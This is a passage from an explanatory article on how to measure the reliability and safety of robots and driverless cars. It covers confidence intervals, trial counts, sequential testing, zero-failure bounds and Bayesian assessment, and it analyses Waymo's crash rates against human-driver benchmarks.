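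The operators and π0.7 failed equally often, in about a fifth of their attempts, but the partial scores show that π0.7 failed earlier or more completely. The operators averaged 90.9% progress and π0.7 averaged 85.6%. If a successful fold counts as 100% progress, the operators got on average about 53% of the way through their failed attempts, and π0.7 only about 28%. Someone deciding whether to stand near a robot would want to know much more about these failures, including where the arms went.

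### How precise is a success rate?

Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 trials out of 20. Its measured success rate is 90%, but a better or worse robot could have had the same result by luck. If the true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* trials is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* trials succeed. This is the binomial distribution. To get a 95% confidence interval, a statistician looks for the values of *p* that would make the result surprising. With a true rate of 68%, a robot would get 18 or more successes only 2.5% of the time. With a true rate of 99%, it would get 18 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. The interval therefore runs from roughly 68% to 99%. At the bottom of that range the robot fails almost one time in three, and at the top about one time in 100.

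More trials narrow the interval, but slowly. With 180 successes in 200 trials, it runs from about 85% to 94%, so ten times as many trials make it a little under a third as wide. Error bars can also make results look more precise than they are. Amin and colleagues draw theirs at one standard error, which makes them about half as wide as a 95% interval.

Apparent ties call for the same caution. If π0.7's 80% success rate had come from 16 successes in 20 trials, for instance, the confidence interval would run from 56% to 94%, so its true rate could be well above or well below the operators'.

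### Why comparisons need so many trials

Comparing two policies is harder still, because luck affects both results. Suppose one policy succeeds in 15 of 20 trials and another in 18 of 20, which a company might well announce as an improvement from 75% to 90%. If the policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 40% of the time.

A standard formula gives the approximate number of trials that each policy needs:

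n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and a 20% chance of missing a real one. Halving the difference between p₁ and p₂ roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, because the difference is squared.

| True success rates | Trials needed of each policy |
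|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | about 17 |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 95% and 90% | about 430 |

Twenty trials can distinguish a good policy from a poor one, but not from a slightly better one. As their robots improve, companies more often need to compare policies that perform similarly.

Testers can save effort by stopping as soon as the answer looks clear, but doing this carelessly makes false positives more likely. When no real difference exists, a tester who checks an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first positive result will still find one about 19% of the time. Sequential tests solve this problem by setting stricter stopping rules in advance.

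The classic version, by the statistician Abraham Wald, is easy to run by hand. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a robot succeeds 90% of the time or only 70%. The buyer starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 9/7 after each success and divides it by 3 after each failure. The robot passes if the score reaches 16 and fails if it drops below 0.21. The robot can therefore pass after 12 trials if it succeeds in all of them, or fail after two if it fails both. A fixed-length test with the same error limits needs 28 trials.

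Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, apply sequential testing to comparing two robot policies whose success rates are both unknown. They compare each practical method with an ideal version of Wald's test that no real tester could run, and count the method as near-optimal if it stops within ten trials, or 25%, of the ideal. Even so, one of their comparisons needed about ten times as many trials as researchers normally run. Sequential testing saves the most trials when the gap between the two success rates is large, and a small gap still takes many trials to detect.

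More trials don't help if the tester favours one policy. A tester who hopes the new model will win may unintentionally lay its shirts flatter or overlook a crooked sleeve. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) addresses this with blind, randomised trials comparing policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. In a blind trial, the tester doesn't know which policy is running. Random order spreads the effects of a worn gripper or fading afternoon light across both kinds of policy. Companies could adopt both precautions with the robots they already have.

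Trials in a single laboratory still use only that laboratory's tables, objects and usual practices. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) spread their trials across seven academic institutions that used the same type of robot. They collected more than 600 paired trials of seven policies without fixing the tasks and rooms in advance. They found that the resulting ranking of the policies was more accurate than one from conventional, centralised testing.

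Seven policies make 21 pairs, so splitting the trials evenly would give each pair only about 29. Pooling the results helps, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, that is also evidence about how A compares with C. But a ranking only compares the policies with each other, so the best of the seven might still drop one plate in three.

### What the trials leave out

None of the success criteria for π*0.6 involves a bystander. The test robot is a pair of arms fixed in place, and people affect the score only by judging the result. A policy could therefore pass every test without having to detect a person's hand on the table.

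Harm doesn't affect the score unless it also spoils the task. Amin and colleagues illustrate their method with a laundry attempt in which the robot's left arm swings up and crumples a shirt it has already folded. The robot recovers and folds the shirt again, so the attempt counts as a success. That score is right for folding, but the swing would have mattered far more than the folding if somebody had been leaning over the table.

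Pursuing throughput may even make this worse. Ai and colleagues have π0.7 work faster than about 85% of its training recordings. The 2025 version of *π*0.6* describes a setting that makes the policy favour high-scoring movements more strongly, and warns that turning it up too far can make the motions overly aggressive. The researchers kept the setting moderate, but a tester who counted only successes per hour would have no reason to object to an aggressive motion that worked.

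Testers also choose the scenes. Amin and colleagues tested each policy in the setting where it had practised. This makes sense for a factory, where the robot will keep building the same boxes, but a company cannot practically run hundreds of practice attempts in every customer's home. Testers sometimes choose difficult tasks, though. The diverse laundry policy learned to handle 11 types of item, and the researchers measured it on one of the hardest.

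Some failures have causes outside the robot's immediate surroundings. Physical Intelligence reports that most of the early applications outside developers built with its newer models ran the model on remote computers, and that some had trouble with their network connections. Tests in a laboratory with a reliable connection wouldn't show what a robot does when new commands stop arriving halfway through a reach.

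### Do long runs and intervention rates fill the gap?

Robot companies can reply that they no longer rely on short trials. A robot that makes coffee all day has to cope with its own mess, since nobody tidies the counter between attempts. Customers' sites also have awkward objects that a tester might not think of. A Physical Intelligence partner that packs online orders wrote, in an account the company published, that throughput and reliability had improved considerably with each model from π0 to π0.6. The partner has a commercial interest in saying so, but it also has a practical reason to care whether the robots work, because it has to ship the orders.

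The reply is partly right about reliability, but an uninterrupted run can still include mistakes, because a robot can spill a drink, wipe the counter and carry on. The company's description of its 13-hour session could fit a robot that made every drink perfectly or one that wasted a few, and a count of failed drinks would show which it was.

Long runs also contain less information than the number of attempts suggests, because attempts in one place resemble each other. Statisticians correct for this with

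effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where *n* is the total number of attempts, *m* is the number in each place, and ρ measures how alike the results within one place are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). Suppose ρ is 0.2. Then 300 attempts spread over 30 homes are worth about 107 independent ones, while 300 attempts in three homes are worth only about 14. For predicting what a robot will do in a new home, ten attempts in each of many homes are much better than a hundred in each of a few. By this standard, Figure's trials in 30 unfamiliar homes had a better design than a long session in one, even though the robots completed only 56% of them.

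Intervention rates have a different weakness because they reflect the supervisor's behaviour as well as the robot's. A nervous operator stops the arm whenever it moves oddly, while a relaxed one waits to see what happens. If operators relax over a year, the intervention rate will fall even if the robot has learned nothing. Physical Intelligence notes that corrections depend on a person's ability to pick the right moment to step in. Companies could make the figure far more useful by recording why the operator intervened, so that freeing a stuck sleeve is counted separately from pulling an arm away from someone's face.

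Even a well-run, carefully recorded session covers only a small amount of use. The hypothetical home robot that falls on a child once in a million loads of laundry would complete 50 loads without such a fall 99.995% of the time.

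## How much operation is needed to show that serious harm is rare

A record without serious harm is good evidence that a robot is safe only if it covers enough operation that a dangerous robot would probably have caused such harm. Statisticians can calculate how much operation is enough.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a machine causes serious harm at a constant average rate *r*. Let *T* be its exposure, meaning the miles, hours or task attempts over which someone counts the harm. Divide *T* into *n* short pieces. The chance of harm in each piece is about *rT*/*n*, so the chance that all of them pass without harm is

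(1 − rT/n)^n

As the pieces get shorter, this approaches e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. Setting the chance of a clean record to 5% gives

e^(−rT) = 0.05

rT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0

T ≈ 3.0/r

To show with 95% confidence that a machine causes serious harm at a rate below *r*, testers must operate it without serious harm for three times the average wait for one harm at rate *r*. A machine with that rate or a higher one would run that long without harm at most 5% of the time. The probability that the machine is safe also depends on what the testers knew beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

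Kalra and Paddock applied this method to autonomous cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

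Even a safe fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average in 275 million miles, so it would pass only 5% of the time. A fleet twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time.

A single death raises the requirement, because an unsafe fleet is more likely to cause "one death or none" than none at all. The equation becomes

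e^(−rT) × (1 + rT) = 0.05

which gives rT ≈ 4.74, or about 435 million miles. With two deaths it is about 578 million.

Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving the improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99. The gap of 25 is only two and a half times the typical chance variation in the fleet's count. Proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

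In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) objects that a fleet of 100 cars is an arbitrary choice. He calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, compared with Kalra and Paddock's figure of 400 years for 100 cars. He is right that large fleets reduce the time needed, and Waymo's 270 million rider-only miles are already close to the smallest of the RAND totals. But Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before selling rides to the public, when its fleet is usually small.

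### A thousand robots for six months

Machinery standards often require a protective function to have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show by operation alone that a whole robot meets this target, a company needs about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. The time this takes depends on the fleet:

| Fleet | Time to reach 3 million hours |
|---|---|
| 10 robots, 16 hours a day | about 51 years |
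| 1,000 robots, 16 hours a day | about 187 days |
| 1,000 home robots, 2 hours a day | about 4 years |
| 100,000 home robots, 2 hours a day | about 15 days |

The last fleet finishes in about two weeks, but only by putting an unproven robot into 100,000 homes. If the robot's true rate of dangerous failures were ten times the target, about 30 would occur in those two weeks. The operating conditions must also resemble the intended use. Robots that work 16 hours a day in a fenced-off area could accumulate 3 million hours without showing how safe they are around people.

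### What the calculation assumes

The bound assumes that the rate of serious harm stays constant, but the rate can rise as machines wear out. In the 187-day test, each of the 1,000 robots works only about 3,000 hours. If a knee joint tends to crack after 5,000 hours, the fleet could finish the test without causing serious harm and begin falling a few months later.

It also assumes that the software stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts testing as support for a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software. In 2025 Waymo recalled software that had let its taxis drive past stopped school buses. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered releases from 20 August until the 5 November release. If the August release introduced the fault, as those dates suggest, driving with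 earlier releases could not have revealed it.

A company that treats its robots as new machines after each update may never finish the test. In 30 days, 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day accumulate 480,000 hours. A month without a dangerous failure would rule out only rates above about 6 such failures per million hours, and the count would then restart if the company updates its robots monthly.

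Moving to a new operating domain also weakens old evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) studied how an insurer could use Waymo's record in four cities to set prices in another. The data covered 648 crashes, regardless of fault, over an estimated 116 million miles. The rate ranged from 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix to about 10 in Austin. Part of this gap may reflect error in the mileage figures, because Jang had to estimate how the miles were divided between cities.

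Insurers deal with such differences by giving each city a credibility weight, which is the share of its estimate that comes from its own record. The rest comes from the average across cities. In Jang's simplest calculation, the weight was 0.12 for Austin and only 0.46 for Phoenix, even after some 47 million miles there.

The model's estimates were very uncertain for cities with no record of their own. The 95% range for Miami ran from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, and even the narrowest, for Denver, ran from 0.2 to 3.9. The middle estimates for new cities were all near or below 1.2, although the four existing cities together averaged 5.6. These middle estimates are probably too low, because Jang's formula for a new city omits the effect of the software version, which in the fitted model multiplies the crash rate by about six for the version in nearly all the records. The width of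 the ranges is more useful, and it would be even greater for deaths or serious injuries, which are rarer than crashes. Home robots raise the same problem, because each delivery puts the robot in a new domain.

Finally, the bound assumes that someone reports every failure. If owners report only half of the dangerous ones, the company needs 6 million hours without a report instead of 3 million. Half is realistic for cars. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers and an estimated total of 382.

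Missing details in operating records can also lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use the records cautiously, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They consider a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. A log might record four errors in 50,000 decisions without showing how many were needless interventions and how many were missed dangers.

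Lorenzo Strigini, a software-reliability researcher whom Jones quotes, agrees that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful because a claim that fails under ideal conditions will also fail under real ones.

### Why engineers doubted testing in 1993

Strigini had made a more general argument decades earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for *t* hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is

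t/(t + s)

If an observer has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and has no other evidence about it, the chance of another 1,000 hours without failure is 50%. Airliner systems had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. For even a 50% chance that the next billion hours would be free of failure, the observer would first have to see a billion failure-free hours, which is about 114,000 years of operation.

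Testing many copies at once still takes too long when failures must be extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

Finding and fixing faults gives diminishing returns, because those that cause the most frequent failures tend to appear first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures rose about 3.6-fold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new and worse fault.

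The robot target is a thousand times less demanding than the airliner target, so operating a large fleet could be enough to show that it has been met, but engineers need evidence before a large fleet exists. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that complex software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. Suppose a learned policy makes a dangerous movement once in 100 hours, and a separate, simple stopping device misses one in 10,000 of these movements. Together they would allow one dangerous movement per million hours, and engineers could test the device 30,000 times in a laboratory.

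This works only if the policy and the device fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini warn that separately built systems often fail on the same difficult inputs. For example, the policy's cameras and the device's sensor might both miss a child's hand under a towel.

### Counting milder events

An alternative is to count milder events, which happen more often. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet needs only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million without a crash to show that it matches the rate of reported crashes. Using those results as evidence about deaths requires assuming that the machine's mild and severe accidents occur in a known ratio. Softer grippers, for example, might change that ratio by halving the number of pinched fingers without making a humanoid less likely to fall on someone.

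Near misses are more common than collisions, and the review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how researchers use them to estimate how often collisions will happen. They fit a curve to the most extreme near misses, measured for example by the seconds left before a collision, and extend it to the point of contact. They assume that collisions are simply closer near misses. This may be true when a car brakes slightly late, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian at all may have had no near misses beforehand.

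A related method splits a dangerous failure into steps. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), a robot repeatedly predicts where a person's body will be. The researchers estimate dangerous failures per hour as

predictions per hour × chance that a prediction is wrong × chance that a wrong prediction leads to dangerous contact

They measure the second term on recorded human movements. For the third, they replay the wrong predictions in simulation, with the person placed at random around the robot. This produces data much faster than waiting for accidents, but the answer depends on whether the simulated positions resemble real ones, and people don't stand at random around a robot that is holding something for them.

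### Combining prior evidence with operation

Engineers have usually inspected the design, tested the brakes and run simulations before a machine operates around the public, so they already have some evidence about its safety. Bayesian inference combines the confidence this gives them with later results, but it normally requires assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few could justify so many numbers.

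Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the assessor. The assessor might say only "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers." Of all the sets of probabilities that fit this statement, they use the one least favourable to the car. If the car has a clean record, that set gives it a 90% chance of being exactly 100 times safer than human drivers and a 10% chance of being slightly worse than them.

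The rest is a calculation with odds. The assessor starts at 9 to 1 in the car's favour and needs 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence, so the evidence must multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Driving *n* miles without a death multiplies them by e^((p − g)n), where *p* is the human death rate and *g* is the goal, a hundredth of *p*. This gives

n = ln(19/9)/(p − g) ≈ 69 million miles

which is a quarter of the RAND figure. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds must grow 171-fold and the requirement rises to 476 million miles. For the robot target, with a goal 100 times stricter, the same formula gives about 755,000 hours with 90% prior confidence and 5.2 million with 10%. The fleet of 1,000 robots would need about 47 days or 325 days.

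The saving depends on the 90%, which has to come from real evidence, such as a simple safety mechanism that engineers have checked thoroughly, rather than from a company's enthusiasm for its product. With Zhao and colleagues' assumptions, one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because, in the least favourable case, a car that met its goal would almost never kill anyone, so a death suggests that the car missed the goal.

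Zhao and colleagues extend the method to new software and new cities. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company then updates it. The further miles depend on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

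The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the calculation for the new version includes no evidence about its design, only an 80% belief that it is at least as safe as the old one. An assessor with fresh evidence about the new design could do better by starting again.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car moving from winter to summer driving in the same city. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter scenarios helps less and less.

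A company can also release its robots in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses the example of a new airliner, which at first needs only enough evidence to support six months of flights by a small fleet. If those flights are safe, they help support a longer period with more aircraft. Each stage still has to be acceptable before it begins, and operation alone supports only slow growth. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, after 1,000 clean hours there is a 95% chance that about the next 53 hours will also be clean. If a company goes straight from 1,000 robot-hours to the next 20,000, the formula gives a 1 in 21 chance that they will all be clean, so any greater confidence has to come from other evidence.

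## Crash rates of driverless taxis

By releasing its taxis in stages, Waymo has built a record long enough to compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. Taxi companies and human drivers report crashes under very different rules, so researchers spend most of their effort making the two crash counts comparable.

### What counts as a crash

Most American data on driverless crashes come from reports that companies must file under the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued in 2021. The order applies to certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems or level 2 driver assistance. Until June 2025 it covered almost any contact, and one company reported that a car had scraped its underside while turning into a car park. NHTSA then raised the threshold for property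 damage to roughly the level at which human drivers must tell the police, which is $1,000 in California and Texas. Counts from before and after that month are not directly comparable.

Figures for human drivers come mainly from police records, which miss many crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.

Figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) show that the choice of definition can reverse the result. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They studied Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles of driving from 2021 to 2024.

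| What counts as a crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported incident, after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones | 372 | 7.4 | no matching count |
| A crash that a reasonable person would report to the police | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| The same, with an injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

With matching definitions, Waymo's cars crash about a third as often as people. Waymo's figure of 7.4 and the human figure of 4.06 misleadingly suggest that its cars crash almost twice as often, because they define crashes differently. When Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work at Waymo, included every crash with any damage, they could not tell whether the cars did better or worse than people, because no human count used the same threshold.

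Another mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The second rate is the right comparison for a taxi fleet, because the fleet's count includes every crash that one of its cars was in.

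### Building the human benchmark

Waymo publishes its comparison on its safety hub, a web page with data files that list its miles, its crashes and the matching NHTSA report numbers. The human benchmark starts from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways, and Waymo then adjusts it in two ways.

Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for crashes with any injury because some are never reported to police. A national estimate puts the share reported at 68%, so Waymo divides the recorded number by 0.68, which raises it by about 47%. It then finds that its cars have 82% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, compared with about 74% fewer without the correction. Reporting rates may differ from city to city. Waymo doesn't correct its benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly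 better than they are.

The other adjustment is for where the cars drive. Waymo divides each city into small areas and calculates

benchmark = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … 

where *h* is the human crash rate in an area and *w* is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose people have four crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 1.6. A taxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with 3.4, since people covering those same streets in those proportions would crash that often. If the fleet's own rate were 2, it would look worse than people on the citywide figure and much better on the adjusted one.

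The adjustment doesn't cover time of day, because the public figures for human mileage are annual averages. People crash more often late at night. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, so Waymo's cars may do more of their driving at night. If they do, the benchmark crash rate is a little too low for a fair comparison.

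### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of March 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 220.6 million rider-only miles. The benchmark was 0.23 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so the expected number for human drivers is

220.6 × 0.23 ≈ 51

or about 50 with the unrounded benchmark. Waymo reports 47 fewer than that, which leaves three.

With only three crashes, luck could have affected the count. The 95% confidence interval for the fleet's true average over that distance is 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes, compared with about 50 for human drivers. Waymo's true reduction could be as small as 83% or as large as 99%, so the reported 94% is less precise than it looks, but even an 83% reduction would be a very large improvement.

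In September Waymo extended the data to the end of June, and 271.3 million miles.

| Crashes to June 2026, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

There were still three serious crashes, now compared with about 58 expected, and the interval for the reduction narrowed slightly to 85–99%. The count could rise later because Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and lists a case as unknown until it obtains the report.

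Subtracting one release's totals from the next gives a rough check on recent driving, which the cumulative figures might hide. Between March and June, Waymo's cars drove another 50.7 million miles and had about 27 injury crashes, or 0.53 per million miles. Their rate up to March was 0.71, so there is no sign that the fleet's rapid growth has made its cars more dangerous.

In its post about the new data, Waymo wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. The number is an estimate of avoided injury crashes, with one injured person assumed in each. Without the correction for unreported crashes, it would be about 510. It also assumes that people would otherwise have driven all the miles the taxis drove, including the empty ones.

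### The insurers' study

Teoh and colleagues accounted for unreported crashes by removing the ones that people wouldn't have reported from the driverless count, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They began with 1,692 records from all companies, which described 977 separate incidents. They dropped those that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or weren't crashes, along with two that had no usable description, which left 736.

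For each of these incidents, the reviewers read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They disregarded the cost of broken sensors, since a light bump can ruin an expensive one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents and counted the maybes as crashes, which raises the companies' crash counts. Of the 159, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of those had no human driver. Only Waymo had published its mileage, so the reviewers could not calculate a crash rate for any other company.

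| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result is too uncertain to mean much, because with two crashes in 555,000 miles, the true rate could be from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. The overall reduction is much more certain, with an interval from 60% to 75%. The human rate of 4.06 gives the most weight to the areas where people drive most. Weighting it by Waymo's miles instead lowers it only to about 3.8 and the reduction only to 67%.

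The San Francisco results are harder to interpret. Waymo's hub lists reductions of 90% in injury crashes and 94% in serious ones, while Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in police-reportable crashes.

Part of the gap arises because the 35% figure includes crashes that only dented a door. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues' figures give a reduction of about 75%, though from only five Waymo crashes. Some minor crashes by human drivers may also be missing from the data. More than half of the police-reported crashes around San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 43% around Los Angeles, which has the same reporting threshold. Police around San Francisco therefore probably record relatively few minor crashes, which would lower the human total. Teoh and colleagues applied the same standard to Waymo's crashes in every area.

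Most of the remaining gap probably arises because the figures cover different streets. Waymo's cars drove mainly in San Francisco itself, but Teoh and colleagues' human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland. Their human injury rate is 1.27 per million miles, or about 1.87 after correcting for unreported crashes. That is still far below Waymo's benchmark of 6.71, which is weighted towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's San Francisco injury rate of 0.67 would be a 64% reduction from the corrected human rate.

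Waymo's benchmark is fairer for cars that seldom left the city, because people also crash more often on crowded streets. But the San Francisco result depends heavily on a model that Waymo's own researchers helped to build, as the difference between 64% and 90% shows. With either benchmark, Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than people do.

### Which crashes become rarer

Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies by type of crash. By its figures to June 2026, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers over the same distance. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected for human drivers. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

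In most of the Waymo taxis' crashes with other vehicles, the other driver probably hit the taxi. Among two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Teoh and colleagues found 13 in which another vehicle hit a Waymo and two in which a Waymo hit another vehicle. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. If the taxis were causing these crashes by braking abruptly, the rate should be higher than for human-driven cars. But with only 13 crashes, the 40% figure is uncertain, and there may be no real difference.

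*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. This comparison doesn't require mileage, so it can include companies that don't publish theirs. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' written accounts by crash type, and compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a much smaller share for driverless cars, between 23% and 46% of the human share depending on the definitions. For single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, the corresponding figure was between 19% and 56%.

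Combined with Waymo's lower overall crash rate, the smaller share of these crashes suggests that its cars have improved most at junctions and at staying on the road. The share alone doesn't prove that these crashes became rarer, because other types might have become more common. The single-vehicle result is the stronger of the two, because the model tended to put too many crashes into that category and correcting its errors makes the difference larger. NHTSA's data don't include enough about the vehicles' directions to check the turning crashes in the same way.

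Jang also found that towing is a poor measure of severity. Companies reported 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. Operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if it is barely scratched.

### Objections to Waymo's record

The average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody publishes how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are fair, but they don't show whether a Waymo is safer than a careful taxi driver. Still, even at the top of the interval for Waymo's serious crash rate, a group of drivers would have to be more than six times safer than average to match it. Newer cars don't explain the gap. Waymo's study with the reinsurer Swiss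 Re, which covered insurance claims over 25 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than for recent models. Teoh and colleagues add that beating human drivers doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

Waymo excludes freeways from both its own data and the human data because its cars have driven few freeway miles without a driver. The comparison is therefore fair for city streets but provides no evidence about crashes at 70 miles an hour. The cities in the data also have little snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's cars and human drivers may also use different mixes of ordinary streets. In Teoh and colleagues' data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so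 part of Waymo's advantage in that study could come from driving on slower roads.

In Jang's data, 52% of the driverless cars that crashed had no passenger, so nobody inside could be hurt. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with a passenger, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human injury rates. Waymo points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain the whole result. A home robot gets no similar reduction in injuries, because the people it might hurt are always outside it.

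Waymo wrote the crash reports, supplied the mileage and designed the benchmark, but the law requires it to report the crashes, and NHTSA can investigate gaps. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, praised the company's care in making the Waymo and human data comparable, in a comment that Waymo (2026) published with its June release. The IIHS study is a better check because its authors judged the crashes themselves, but they too had to use Waymo's mileage. Teoh and Kidd had also earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. A moderate error in the mileage would hardly change the result. If Waymo had driven only half the miles it reports, human drivers would still have had about 29 serious crashes over the same distance, compared with Waymo's three.

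The companies' wording is a subtler problem, because researchers learn what happened largely from their accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but Jang's language model recognised only seven of these from the companies' descriptions. Jang therefore used the contact points to work out who had hit whom. Outsiders' readings don't suggest that Waymo is hiding many crashes it caused. The newsletter Understanding AI looked at 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure in which a front wheel came off.

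There are still too few deaths for a firm comparison. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about six per 271 million miles, the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, but it counts them among its serious crashes, so at most three can have been fatal. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. One or none would be fairly good evidence of a lower death rate, although 271 million miles is still just short of the distance Kalra and Paddock would require even with no deaths.

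### Tesla's robotaxis

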